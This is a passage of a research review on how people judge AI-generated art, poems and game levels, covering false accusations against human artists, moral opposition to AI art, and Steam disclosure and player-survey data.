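Respondents judged by style, although Alexander had warned them not to. If exactly half the pictures in each style had been human work, respondents would have called about 75 percent of the nineteenth-century-style pictures human, compared with 31 percent of the digital art. Most respondents thought a human had painted every Impressionist picture except the Gauguin, which was the only one a human had painted. Sixty percent thought AI had made *The Apotheosis of Homer* by Ingres, one of the painters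 who signed the protest against photography. The Greek lettering on its temple may have looked like gibberish to people who could not read it.

Professional artists did better, averaging 66 percent, but even those who also hated AI art averaged only 68 percent. Five people got 49 of the 50 pictures right, which is almost impossible by luck. An artist who tried an early version told Alexander that one AI picture, a ruined gateway, was "superficially detailed, but all the details are bad and incoherent". She said human artists leave a detail vague when they don't know what it should be. Her skill supports Nelson Goodman's view that people can learn to see differences they once missed.

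### Favourites

After judging the pictures, respondents named their favourite. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of the 9,152 people who had both named a favourite and judged who made it. Of these people, 76.6 percent thought a human had made their favourite. Other respondents thought a human had made those pictures only 54.6 percent of the time.

Chen and colleagues found that respondents were, on average, 22.1 percentage points more likely to call a picture human if it was their favourite. The margin of error was less than 3 points, even after allowing for differences between pictures. The estimate adjusts for the fact that some people call most pictures human and some pictures look human to almost everyone. For example, if half of all respondents call a picture human, a respondent who calls pictures human 8 points more often than average would have about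 a 58 percent chance of doing so, or about 80 percent if the picture is her favourite.

People were more likely to say a human had made a picture if it was their favourite, and this was true for all 50 pictures. The increase was almost the same whether AI had made the favourite (21.8 points) or a human had (22.4 points). It was 22.6 points among the 4,704 people who had never seen any of the pictures before, so respondents weren't simply recognising famous paintings.

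People's preferences were a poor guide to whether AI had made a picture. AI had made 55.6 percent of their favourites, compared with 52.2 percent of the other pictures they judged. The most popular picture, an AI-made scene called "Riverside Cafe", was the favourite of 642 people.

### People who dislike AI art

Alexander also asked respondents to rate AI art from 1 to 5 on a purely artistic level, leaving aside social questions such as whether it plagiarises artists. The table compares those who gave the lowest and highest ratings.

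| | Lowest opinion of AI art | Highest opinion of AI art |
|---|---|---|
| Chose an AI-made favourite | 47% | 60% |
| Of these, thought a human had made it | 80% | 56% |
| Did both | 37% | 34% |
| Other people who thought the same AI-made favourites were human | 54% | 38% |
| Correct answers on the whole test | 64% | 60% |

Of the 1,106 people in the group with the lowest opinion of AI art, about 520 chose an AI-made picture as their favourite of the 50. Roughly 410 of those 520, more than a third of the whole group, thought a human had made it.

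The people who loathed AI art showed no preference for it when they didn't know which pictures were AI-made, but they avoided it far less than their opinion would suggest. AI had made 52 percent of the pictures, and this group picked an AI-made favourite slightly less often than people choosing at random would have. Alexander's conclusion that they preferred AI art, which he based partly on their two most popular favourites both being AI-made, therefore goes too far.

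People with the lowest opinion of AI art had the highest average score of any opinion group at spotting AI. Yet when their favourite picture was AI-made, they recognised it as AI only 20 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the keenest admirers of AI art. One reason is that the AI pictures they liked looked human-made to most other people too. But even when both groups chose the same AI picture, those with the lowest opinion of AI art were about 9 percentage points more likely to think a human had made it.

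This is evidence against anyone who claims to dislike the look of all AI art. In their defence, Alexander fairly suggests that they may be tired of seeing bad AI pictures of the kind he had screened out. The result is not evidence against people who object to how developers trained the generators, because someone who finds AI pictures beautiful but thinks they rely on stolen work could honestly have given them the highest rating.

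### Why liking and belief go together

A viewer who loves "Riverside Cafe" may like it more because she first decided that a person painted it. Her own guess would then have the same effect as a label. Respondents named their favourite after judging all the pictures, so some may even have chosen it from those they had already called human. If this is the explanation, the link between liking a picture and thinking a person made it should be strongest among people who dislike AI art. It was, at 24.8 points in the group with the lowest opinion of AI art and 16.6 in the group with the highest.

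Alternatively, she may have liked the picture first, assumed that a machine could not have moved her, and concluded that a person must have made it. This would explain why the link was still strong among admirers of AI art. Some respondents reasoned this way. One wrote, "i dont feel like ai would be this creative". But words such as "beauty", "soul" and "creative" appeared as praise in only 1.7 percent of the written explanations, while 13.9 percent mentioned technical clues such as hands or errors.

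She may also have noticed something in the picture that led to both opinions. If the café tables seemed carefully arranged to her, she might both like the scene and suspect that a person made it. The adjustments account for how human a picture looks to people in general, but not for what one viewer sees in it. Some people may also just want their answers to be consistent.

Chen and colleagues cannot tell these explanations apart, because each predicts that people will call their favourites human-made, and the researchers did not randomly assign which works people liked or who they believed made them. The difference between admirers and opponents of AI art doesn't distinguish the explanations either, since people can admire AI art and still value human work more.

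One proposed experiment might help show whether liking a picture leads people to think a human made it, or the reverse. Researchers could, for example, play pleasant music while people look at pictures, and remind half of them that the music may be lifting their mood. If people treat their own pleasure as a sign of a human maker, the reminder should weaken the link between liking a picture and calling it human-made. If believing in a human maker makes them like a picture more, the reminder should change little.

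The test has other limits. The respondents were readers of one blog who chose to take part, and Alexander had picked pictures that were hard to tell apart. Chen and colleagues did not publish an analysis plan before looking at the data, which left them freer to choose which comparisons to report. The basic link is too large and consistent for this to matter much, but the comparisons between smaller groups deserve more caution. The AI pictures also date from 2024 or earlier, and generators have improved since.

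In *Artt in the Age of Artifficial Intelligence*, Lantz endorses the writer Max Read's broader objection that the quiz measures reactions to "a series of jpegs, stripped of all context". Denis Dutton would probably have agreed, since the quiz hid what each maker had achieved. The quiz is therefore good evidence about how AI pictures look, but it cannot refute the view that a picture's history is part of its worth.

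### Poems

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), Brian Porter and Edouard Machery ran a similar test with poems. They asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in the style of ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and kept the first five for each. In their first experiment, 1,634 people each read five real poems by one poet and five imitations. Participants were right about whether a poem was written by a human or AI 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance, because they were more likely to think a human had written an imitation than a real poem.

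In the second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems, five by human poets and five by ChatGPT, on qualities such as beauty and rhythm. Porter and Machery told one group that poets had written all ten and another that AI had. They didn't tell the remaining 230 people who wrote the poems, and asked them to guess after rating each one. On average, this group gave the ChatGPT poems 5.30 out of 7 for overall quality and the human poems 4.18. They guessed that a human had written 61 percent of the ChatGPT poems and 55 percent of the human poems.

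Chen and colleagues reanalysed these 230 people's answers. For each extra point a reader gave a poem, the chance that they thought a human wrote it rose by 11.5 percentage points. Readers rated the poems they believed were by humans 0.89 points higher than those they believed were by AI. Labels produced a similar difference of 0.81 points between readers told that poets had written everything and readers told that AI had. But the human label named a well-known poet, so some of its effect may come from the poet's reputation.

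These readers rated each poem before guessing its author, so they could not have picked a favourite to match guesses they had already given. They may still have guessed privately as they read, since the consent page said the study was about authorship.

Porter and Machery think readers expected AI poems to be worse, found the imitations easier to understand, and took their own enjoyment as a sign of a human author. The explanations readers gave in the first experiment support this. They used some version of "doesn't make sense" 144 times about the real poems and 29 times about the imitations.

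In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), the computer scientist Ernest Davis judged the imitations much less favorably. His verdict is compatible with the results, because about 90 percent of the people in the first experiment read poetry a few times a year at most. Experienced readers might value the difficulties that put these people off.

Readers with some training in the humanities have also had trouble telling a newer AI poet's work from human poetry. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 32 humanities students and 18 graduates each judged six poems, three by established poets and three by an AI persona called Naomi Efron. They were right in 153 of 300 cases, or 51 percent. This gives no sign that they could reliably tell the poems apart, though the test was too small to rule out a modest ability to do so.

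### Mario and Sokoban levels

Bazzaz and Cooper had 142 players each try six game levels picked at random from a set of 60. Human designers had made half of the set, and published generators had made the other half. Some of the generators were language models, while others searched for layouts that satisfied a set of rules. The researchers left out generated levels that were impossible to finish or had visible faults, such as incomplete pipes. Players named the right maker 53 percent of the time, which could be chance.

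Players rated levels they believed a human had made at an average of 3.72 for fun on a five-point scale, compared with 2.92 for levels they believed AI had made. Whether a human or AI had actually made the level made no significant difference.

Players often drew opposite conclusions from the same clue. One Mario level began with an enemy right next to the player. "No human would ever program a game in this manner," one player wrote. Another took it as a sign of a human designer who wanted to annoy people. Frequent players were more confident in their guesses but no more accurate, and people who rarely played did better than weekly or daily players.

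Many players said they had based their guess on how fun or frustrating the level was, so enjoyment probably influenced their guesses at least some of the time. Players spent a median of 42 seconds on each level, so their ratings are weak evidence of how suspicion would affect someone 20 hours into a story.

### Human artists accused of using AI

Wrong guesses do harm when they become accusations. Suppose a website shows 90 pictures by people and 10 by AI, and a visitor tells them apart as well as the average person in Alexander's test. She would suspect about 33 of the human pictures and 6 of the AI pictures, so about 85 percent of her suspicions would be wrong. Real accusers probably do better, because they can keep quiet when unsure and many AI pictures have visible faults. But where people still make most of the work, even a fairly careful accuser can be wrong more often than right.

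Digital artists are especially likely to have their work mistaken for AI. In Alexander's test, 84 percent of people thought AI had made *Victorian Megaship*, a digital picture by Mitchell Stuart. *When online commenters 'detect' my art as AI* (Revoy, 2026) shows that the comic artist David Revoy has collected dozens of comments that take his work for AI, even though he makes all of it by hand and posts time-lapse recordings. He adds that generators learned from more than 20 years of his art without his consent. If so, the training that wronged him may also have made AI pictures look more like his, which leads people to doubt his work.

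Software can make false accusations more convincing. Willison (2024) quotes the artist Johanna Tarkela, who was upset that people were treating a "detection site" as proof that her work was AI-generated. She asked people to look up artists and compare their portfolios before accusing them.

Game developers face similar accusations. A Steam review called the role-playing game *Shrine's Legacy* AI trash and said its makers had used ChatGPT. The developers replied that they had spent years on it and worked only with human artists, according to theGeek. In December 2025 The Escapist, a games magazine, accused *Blue Prince* of using generative AI, according to Spilled's *Blue Prince developer Tonda Ros denies using any AI in the game*. The game's publisher replied that it contained no AI and had taken eight years to make, according to PC Gamer's *Blue Prince is 'the result of 8 years of development'*.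 Creative Bloq's *How should game developers respond to AI art accusations?* describes how some small developers now ask strangers online whether their art looks like AI, even when they drew it themselves or know who did.

Sometimes even the accused artist cannot be sure whether a work contains AI-generated material. When players accused Sean Dove of using AI for a *Fortnite* picture inspired by *Back to the Future*, he revealed its layers one by one to show how he had built it. But he had taken the clocks in the background from an image search and admitted that one might be AI-made, according to Push Square's *Fortnite Artist Fights Back Against Generative AI Accusations from Fans* (2025).

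The studio behind *Crime Scene Cleaner* had the same difficulty in 2026, when reviewers accused it of using AI. It said a staff artist had drawn a prominent logo that some players might think looked like AI. But it had also bought ready-made art from online shops and could not be certain that none of it was AI-made, so the accusers may have been right about other parts of the game. The studio replaced some of the disputed art, and the complaints died down, according to Plagiarism Today's *Game Developer Falsely Accused of Using AI* (2026).

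In a Chinese community that commissions anime-style illustrations, people have held public trials, called "AI duidu" or drawing bets, to decide whether an artist used AI. Shen and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had been involved in one. Someone who suspects an artist challenges her to draw a new picture on a livestream, to the accuser's specifications. Both sides often give money to a go-between, and an accuser may win two or three times the price of the commission. Community members watch the artist work and vote on whether she used AI for the disputed picture. The go-between then pays the winner.

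The livestream is better evidence than a finished picture because it shows how the artist works, but it cannot prove how she made an earlier picture. A skilled artist could have used AI for the earlier picture, and an honest one could draw badly with a crowd watching and money at stake. None of the 17 people interviewed described a case that had ended in the artist's favour. That doesn't mean the accusations were true, because only three of the 17 were accused artists and many of the bets had been called off. One of the three later reported online bullying to the police.

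*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites evidence that accusations of using AI have disproportionately affected Black and other nonwhite authors. It adds that newcomers are at greater risk because they have not yet developed a recognisable style. They also have fewer old works to show when asked for proof.

### Objecting to a process nobody can see

None of this refutes an objection to how AI art is made, just as a shirt's quality doesn't refute an objection to sweatshops. But people who object need a label to know which art to refuse. A player who avoids art that looks AI-made will buy some AI art and reject some human art. Because people are quickest to suspect digital pictures, the human artists she wrongly rejects will mostly be digital illustrators, whose livelihoods she may be trying to protect.

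How much missing attribution matters depends on why someone objects to AI art. Someone who cares only about quality loses little by being fooled, because a flaw she can't see doesn't spoil the picture for her. But people who care about consent or jobs can't tell from the picture whether artists agreed or anyone lost work.

People who value art as contact with another person have a harder problem, because the feeling of contact is unreliable. Of those who chose the AI-generated "Riverside Cafe" as their favourite, 88 percent thought a human had made it. They can reply that they were deceived, much as a grandchild would be by letters that an AI had written in a grandmother's name. That is a good reply, but if a program can produce the feeling, then whether they feel it in front of a picture is no evidence of whether a person or a program made it.

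Sketches, layered files and recordings are much better evidence than a viewer's impression. They take the artist's time, though, and Revoy's recordings have not stopped the comments. An objector who wants to protect artists should at least ask to see such evidence before accusing anyone.

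## Would opponents relent if the harms were removed?

A player who learns that the art she enjoyed in a game was AI-generated may say she would have refused the game if she had known. One way to find out why is to ask what would change her mind. If she is worried about illustrators' incomes, learning that those incomes are safe should reassure her. Some opponents say nothing would change their minds. Psychologists treat that answer as a sign of moral conviction, and some suspect that people first feel opposed to AI and find reasons afterwards. But the answer can also come from a considered principle, and some of those principles would allow AI art if developers made it differently.

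### Three tests of moral conviction

The usual questions for testing whether opponents would relent come from 1997 work by the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca. Scott et al. (2016) adapted them in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* to ask Americans about altering the genes of plants and animals. Participants said whether they opposed the practice and whether they agreed with three further statements.

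One statement was that the practice "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Agreeing with it shows consequence insensitivity, which means saying one would oppose a practice however great its benefits or small its harms. Another statement was that allowing some of the practice is as wrong as allowing twice as much. The last was that the practice would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought it wasn't wrong.

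These questions would separate some objections to AI art quite well. George Crudo, who complained that AI images drew attention away from human artists on ArtStation, could accept ten such images a year without contradicting himself. An illustrator who thinks scraping is theft should not be swayed by its benefits or by opinion in another country. But she might well think taking two million pictures is worse than taking one million, just as people who think murder is always wrong think two murders are worse than one. So the question about amounts is a poor test of whether she objects on principle.

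The statement about benefits also mentions a ban, so a player who never buys AI art but would let other people buy it has to disagree with the statement, however firm her own refusal is.

### How Americans answered about AI

Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht and colleagues applied these tests to AI in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*. They began with nearly 70,000 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found moral language about AI at levels comparable to those for genetically modified food and vaccines. This language surged after programs such as ChatGPT and DALL-E launched.

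Headlines are weak evidence of what readers think, and American ones may be unusual. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 12,924 English-language articles from North America, China, India and the Middle East, and found that North American stories about AI leaned towards caution.

The surveys are better evidence. De Mello and colleagues asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, legal tools and companionship. Outright opponents made up 6 to 44 percent of respondents, depending on the use, so at most 44 percent opposed AI art. Most opponents said the practice would be unacceptable even if it had benefits, happened in smaller amounts or was approved of by another culture. An earlier version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* reported that most opponents disregarded risks and benefits for three of four uses, including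 AI art.

"Most opponents" can still be a small part of the public. If 44 percent of Americans opposed AI art and three-quarters of them would never change their minds, those people would make up a third of the population. The real share could be much lower.

People who objected to one use of AI also tended to object to the others. The researchers found that a single general attitude explained the answers best, and took this as a sign that people do not weigh each use separately. But a general principle could produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks developers should not train programs on other people's work without permission has the same reason to reject an image generator and a chatbot.

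People also clearly distinguish between uses. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI, from romance with a robot to criminal sentencing. Each participant saw 12 of them, ticked whether each was risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, and then rated how acceptable it was. These judgments predicted each use's average acceptability rating very accurately. Some people may still be more accepting of AI across all uses, even though some uses are less acceptable to people in general.

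De Mello and colleagues also tested behavior by inviting earlier participants back after 75 and 573 days for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. A moral-opposition score one standard deviation higher was associated with 42 percent less use of AI. These participants were evidently sincere, since they gave up a benefit. But the task did not involve art, and Abel and Johnson's readers offered almost as much for the end of a story when they thought AI had written it as when they thought a person had.

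Opponents with a moral conviction usually defended it in practical terms. De Mello and colleagues suspect that the conviction comes first and the practical reasons later. That may be true of many people, but the surveys cannot establish it, because people often have both kinds of reason. For example, someone who would refuse on principle to buy a stolen bicycle may also object that bicycle theft harms the owners.

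### Learning how a generator works

Three experiments, each with 100 participants, suggest that opposition to AI art does not appear before people know much about the technology, as a gut reaction should. Ionela Bara, who studies the psychology and neuroscience of art at ETH Zurich, describes them in Scientific American's *People who know more about AI art find it less ethical*.

In the first study, people looked at 40 landscapes and portraits that DALL-E 3 had generated in the style of the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Half of the people also read a short text about training and prompting, which mentioned that both can involve artists' names. Those who read the text thought it less acceptable to make the pictures this way, and especially to earn money or prestige from them. Reading it did not change how appealing they found the pictures.

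In the second experiment, Bara and her colleagues told people that some of the pictures had been praised, sold or exhibited. This did not make the pictures more morally acceptable to people who had learned how the program worked.

The third experiment tested whether people automatically link AI art with badness. Participants who had received no explanation saw AI and human Impressionist pictures beside labels such as "AI art" and "good", and had to press a button only when the picture matched the labels. Anyone who made the automatic link should have found some pairings easier than others. Bara reports no strong tendency to make it, and concludes that people learn their moral resistance over time.

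This is decent evidence against the idea that most people recoil from AI art before thinking about it. It is weaker evidence about committed opponents, who may have been rare among the 100 participants. A learned reaction can also become automatic, as when a vegetarian comes to find meat revolting.

The text did not mention consent, payment or jobs, so readers must have found the moral problem themselves, perhaps because the text said that programs use artists' names. Their stronger reaction to profit and acclaim suggests a concern about who deserves the rewards. More than 6,000 artists raised a similar objection in early 2025, when Christie's auctioned AI art for over $700,000, some of it made with models trained on copyrighted work without permission.

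It is unclear whether the text also made the pictures less attractive. *Investigating the Role of AI-Generated Art in Shaping Moral and Aesthetic Judgments*, a conference summary by Bara, Ramsey and Cross, lists aesthetic appeal among the ratings that fell. The experiment had about 50 people in each group, so it could easily have missed a change smaller than half a standard deviation, and AI labels usually lower beauty ratings by less than that.

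The experiments also don't show that expertise turns people against AI. Reading one paragraph about training is different from using AI every week, and Eriksson and colleagues found that Americans with more experience of AI were more accepting of it. People who use AI may discover benefits that Bara's text left out. People who dislike AI also probably avoid it and so gain less experience.

### The dispute over modified food

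Psychologists have argued for a decade about whether opponents of genetically modified food mean it when they say no benefit would change their minds. In the survey by Scott et al., 64 percent of the 803 Americans who gave consistent answers opposed genetic modification, and 71 percent of those opponents wanted it banned whatever the risks and benefits.

Participants also imagined people eating modified food, such as a woman eating tomatoes with added genes that kept them fresh. The firmest opponents rated their disgust at 5.5 out of 9 on average, compared with 4.4 for other opponents and 2.6 for supporters. Scott et al. concluded that arguments about risks and benefits would not influence many opponents. One of the three researchers, Yoel Inbar, later worked on the AI surveys with de Mello. In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin found even firmer opposition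 in Europe, where 87 percent of German opponents and 93 percent of French opponents said that consequences made no difference.

Critics replied that these opponents do care about consequences and expect bad ones. *No absolutism here* (2016) pointed out that in the data from Scott et al., perceived harm, not disgust, was the best predictor of opposition to genetically modified food. *Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* argues that people oppose it because they think it is unsafe and of doubtful value. Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, traced the firmest opposition more to fear, particularly a tendency to feel "creeped out" by strange things, than to disgust.

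The critics' evidence links opposition to perceived harm but does not show which came first. As Scott et al. had anticipated, people who already dislike genetically modified food may come to believe that it is dangerous. To test whether perceived harm causes opposition, researchers would have to change what randomly chosen people believe about the harm and see whether their opposition changes.

Scott et al. also asked the same survey questions about fishing methods that kill dolphins, which are a more helpful comparison for AI art. Of the people who answered consistently, 72 percent wanted these methods banned whatever the benefits. They may have a good principle about killing intelligent animals, and few readers would conclude that they had merely had a gut reaction. Anger, not disgust, distinguished the firmest opponents of these methods from the milder ones. An objection to using artists'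 work without permission resembles the dolphin case, since both concern harm to others, whereas many people worry about modified food because they might eat it. Asking opponents of AI art whether it angers or disgusts them would be an easy way to learn which case their opposition is closer to.

*Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism* (Jauernig, Uhl and Waldhof, 2023) asked supporters mirrored versions of the questions for opponents. Among 636 Germans, opponents agreed with an average of 2.29 of three uncompromising statements, and supporters with 1.42. One of the supporters' statements was that modified crops should be allowed however great the risks and however small the benefits. Those who agreed were probably expressing strong support rather than a willingness to see people poisoned. Some opponents may likewise agree with the statement about a ban because it is the most emphatic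 answer available.

The same survey found no sign that opponents think less carefully than supporters, as both groups solved the same number of short reasoning puzzles. Two-thirds of opponents would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, which means most of them weigh consequences in at least some moral questions.

Even sincere absolutists may be open to the right argument. Inbar, Scott and Rozin reported in a 2019 conference paper, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, that opposition to genetically engineered food responded specifically to moral counter-arguments. If opposition to AI art works the same way, telling someone that AI art is cheap may do nothing if her complaint is that it is unfair.

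### What a fixed refusal can mean

People answering the question about benefits and risks imagine different results from the same practice, but licensing changes the practice. An illustrator who objects to scraping can truthfully say that no benefit would justify it, yet drop her objection to a generator whose developer got every artist's permission and paid them. She would count as insensitive to consequences, although a fair contract would satisfy her.

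Others would give the same answers in the survey but react differently to the contract:

| Reason for refusing | If AI art brought great benefits | If every artist agreed and received payment |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should not use work without permission | Would still object | Would relent |
| A person should make art | Would still object | Would still object |
| Developers cannot be trusted | Would doubt the benefits | Would want proof |
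| AI art feels wrong | Would still object | Would probably still object |

Some opponents may seem stubborn when they actually distrust developers. In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer artists, one participant said that being able to opt out of training would not resolve their concerns, because they did not trust developers to respect the choice. Someone who thinks this way may refuse to imagine harmless AI art because they don't believe assurances that the harm is gone. Better evidence could change their mind, but a survey question that only asks them to assume it would not.

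Other people think it is wrong even to weigh the two sides. *Climate solution or corporate co-optation?*, a study of American and Canadian views on gene-edited crops, suggests that some people see the choice as a "taboo trade-off". Most parents would similarly refuse to name a price for a child. An artist asked how much public benefit would justify taking her work may answer "none" because she thinks the work is not the public's to trade.

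A fixed refusal is not always reasonable. In *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?*, Oldemburgo de Mello (2026) accepts that a principled refusal of AI could be reasonable, but asks whether it actually is, given what is known about AI and about how people come to moralise things. A principle is easier to defend if its holder applies it consistently. For example, someone who objects to training without consent should be as troubled when a game uses AI for translation as when it uses AI to draw monsters.

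### The missing experiment

A direct test would keep the work the same and change only what players hear about how its makers treated people. Researchers could have everyone play the same short game with the same AI pictures, then randomly give each player one of eight accounts of how it was made. The accounts would vary in whether the artists whose work trained the AI had agreed, whether those artists had been paid, and whether the studio had kept or dismissed its illustrators. Another group would hear that the studio's illustrators had drawn everything by hand.

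Suppose players rated the game 5.0 out of 7 when they thought people had drawn it, 4.0 when told the worst story about AI, and 4.7 when told the best. Fair treatment of artists would then have closed 70 percent of the gap. The remaining 0.3 points could reflect a wish for a human maker or a prejudice against AI. Researchers could separate these by also varying how much control a person had over the pictures, which should matter to someone who values human decisions but not to someone who dislikes any use of a generator.

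About 800 people split across the eight versions would give an 80 percent chance of detecting an average effect of 0.2 standard deviations from consent, payment or jobs, because everyone counts towards all three comparisons. Comparing the best AI story with the human one would take about 400 people for each story. Besides rating the game, each player should get a few dollars to keep or spend on the full version, because people can enjoy a game and still refuse to pay for it.

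Players who distrust the developer's claims about licensing would still be a problem. Asking players whether they believed the claims would help, but excluding those who didn't would make the groups less comparable. It would be better to give some players only the developer's word and show others an independent audit. If many more players dropped their objections in the audit group, distrust would explain part of what looked like a fixed refusal.

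Researchers do not seem to have directly tested whether opponents would relent if the harms were removed. Bara gave people a text explaining how training works but did not compare licensed with unlicensed training. The closest test is Zhang and colleagues' experiment on job cuts, where removing the threat to jobs weakened but did not end students' preference for human work. The students heard nothing about whether the artists whose work trained the AI had agreed or been paid, so concern about consent could account for some of the remaining preference.

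## What players say, review and buy

Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from Steam, where players see AI notices while deciding what to buy. The results of surveys, reviews and sales estimates seem to conflict on how much players mind, partly because a survey can include people who would never buy an AI game, while reviews come mostly from people who bought one.

### Steam's disclosure rule

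Since January 2024, Valve has asked developers about generative AI in a form they must complete before Valve reviews their game. Valve's *Content Survey* separates material made beforehand with AI tools, such as art and sound, from material that AI generates while someone is playing. Developers must describe either use and promise that the game contains nothing illegal or infringing. If AI generates material during play, they must also explain how they stop it from producing anything illegal. According to GamingOnLinux's *Valve announces new rules for games with AI Content on Steam* (2024), Valve said the game's store page would include much of what developers wrote in the form.

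A notice that a game uses AI can refer to one poster or to all the dialogue. Buyers depend on the developer's account of how AI was used, and some check it. One reviewer quoted by Bazzaz and Cooper had read that a game used AI only for reference and inspiration, then found hands with three fingers. Others looked up archived store pages to see whether a developer had changed its account.

### Why the counts differ

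By the count McFerran cites, the share of new Steam games with an AI notice rose from 1.7 percent in January 2024 to 49.9 percent in October 2026. It passed half in November. Output Lag's *Steam released 5,253 games in November* (2026) reports that 2,790 of that month's games had a notice, and that the month had more releases than all of 2016. Art is the most common use of AI, according to 松本's *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* (2026).

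Some published figures are far lower because they cover Steam's whole catalogue, most of which came out before the rule existed. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* finds a notice on 13.3 percent of the 141,649 games it checked, but on 41.0 percent of those released so far in 2026. VGC's *Steam games disclosing generative AI use ‘are up 800%’ this year* (2025) reports 7 percent for the catalogue and 20 percent for that year's releases.

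Counts of new releases mostly agree, but Bazzaz and Cooper's figure of 10.3 percent for 2025 is about half of GaugeDB's 20.1 percent. They copied 5,970 games by hand from a list on SteamDB, a site that tracks Steam's catalogue, but also say that more than 10,000 games had a notice by February 2026. Their list seems to have been incomplete or out of date.

Developers can also add a notice long after release. In *Three years of AI on Steam*, the blogger fragwyz checked 53,597 games and used archived pages to date their notices. Of the AI games with significant revenue, 22 percent had added the notice later, many around the time Valve revised its rule in January 2026. The makers of *Crime Scene Cleaner*, who could not vouch for all the art they had bought, added one 20 months after release. Counting notices today therefore overstates how many early buyers saw one, and it also misses developers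 who use AI without disclosing it.

fragwyz projected that notices would reach half of new releases in 2027 or 2028, but they did so within months. Such rapid growth is good evidence that developers find AI useful or cheap. It is poor evidence that players have accepted it, since a game counts as a release even if nobody buys it.

### How many players object?

The most negative survey results come from Quantic Foundry, a company that studies why people play games. Between October and December 2025, it asked optional questions of people who had just taken its free online quiz about their gaming tastes. Of the 1,799 who answered, 85 percent had a negative attitude to generative AI in games, and 63 percent chose the most negative answer. In the company's 2024 survey, 79 percent gave negative answers about games built on blockchain, the technology behind bitcoin.

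Simon Carless, who runs the market research firm GameDiscoverCo, got a much milder result in the summer of 2026 when he asked about 3,800 Steam users how they felt about buying games with any kind of AI notice. His *What do Steam fans really think about AI in games?* reports that about 31 percent viewed such games negatively and 43 percent had no real problem with them. GamesRadar+'s *Survey finds only 31% of Steam users have a problem with AI* lists the full answers, which range from 23.4 percent who had "absolutely no problem with it" to 8.1 percent who would not consider such a game at all.

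Both groups of respondents selected themselves. People who take a quiz about their gaming tastes and then stay for extra questions may care more than most about how games are made. Carless recruited his respondents through giveaways, which probably attract people who care more about getting a game free than about where it came from. He calls them "more committed than normal", so they don't represent ordinary Steam users either.

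In late 2024, the research firm MIDiA asked a representative sample of 6,300 players how they felt about developers using generative AI (Elliott, 2025, *New research*).

| Survey | Date | Respondents | Negative | Neutral or positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elliott | Late 2024 | 6,300 | 19% | 80% |
| Quantic Foundry | Late 2025 | 1,799 | 85% | 15% |
| Carless | Mid-2026 | About 3,800 | 31% | 69% |

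The wording of the questions probably matters as much as the samples. A player asked about AI in games can judge the whole industry, while one asked about buying a game with an AI notice has to imagine a game she might want. A player may feel very negative about AI and still buy a game in which it made one poster, so the 63 percent in one survey and the 8 percent in the other measure different things.

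In Elliott's survey, 60 percent said they were neutral as long as the game was good. Players who object only to poor quality could choose that answer, so the remaining 19 percent is a rough estimate of how many would object even to a good game. The true share may be higher, because some players who would choose "neutral" still had ethical worries when interviewed. One 35-year-old man was happy for AI to add trees to a scene, but said he would not play a game if AI might have put creative workers out of work.

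Researchers could find out how much of the gap comes from wording by asking the same players both how they feel and what they would buy. Until they do, the representative survey is the best guide to players in general, though it is two years old. It suggests that firm opponents are a minority, but one large enough to worry a publisher.

### Uses that players accept

Quantic Foundry found that players were most hostile to AI-made art, music and writing, and least hostile to AI that adjusts a game's difficulty to suit the player, which only about half of respondents viewed negatively. Respondents who cared more about story or customising characters tended to be more hostile to AI, while those who enjoyed gaining levels and powers tended to be less hostile.

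These links support the idea that some players want to hear from a person, and that human authorship matters more to them in a story than in a difficulty setting. But the correlations were only about 0.12 to 0.15, so each explains roughly 2 percent of the variation in attitudes. Most of the disagreement among players comes from something other than what they enjoy in games.

Carless also asked players to describe any uses of AI they would accept. In about half of the 2,100 usable answers, players accepted some uses and rejected others. The acceptable use they mentioned most was programming, with around 239 mentions, compared with 119 for early prototypes and temporary art. Yet 56 percent wanted developers to disclose AI coding tools, and only 8 percent did not. Many players evidently want to know about AI use even when they don't strongly object to it.

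Only 17 percent of the players surveyed believed that developers fully disclosed the AI-generated pictures and sound in their games. This distrust would explain why some players ask for more disclosure but still check for signs of AI themselves, such as strange hands.

### Younger and older players

Quantic Foundry found that 3 percent of players aged 13 to 17 had a positive attitude to generative AI in games, compared with 7 percent of those aged 18 to 24 and 22 percent of those aged 45 or over. If people disliked AI art because it is new, we would expect the reverse, since the youngest players grew up with generators.

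This conflicts with the laboratory evidence. De Rooij's meta-analysis found that AI labels lowered older people's ratings more than younger people's, and Bellaiche and colleagues found no significant link with age. It also conflicts with Elliott's survey, in which players aged 55 and over were more likely to be negative than positive.

Some of the difference may come from who took part. A 50-year-old who fills in an online quiz about gaming motivations is probably keener on technology than most people that age. A representative sample also includes older people who play occasionally and would never come across such a quiz. The results for gender are more consistent, with women more negative than men in both surveys.

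The laboratory experiments and Quantic Foundry's survey may measure different things. A teenager can find a picture just as beautiful after learning that AI made it and still be angry about how the developer treated artists. Some teenagers also hope to work in games, so they have a reason to worry about jobs regardless of how a picture looks. Older people might rate the picture lower but care less about the industry. Both sets of results could then be accurate, although nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

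### Has opposition grown?

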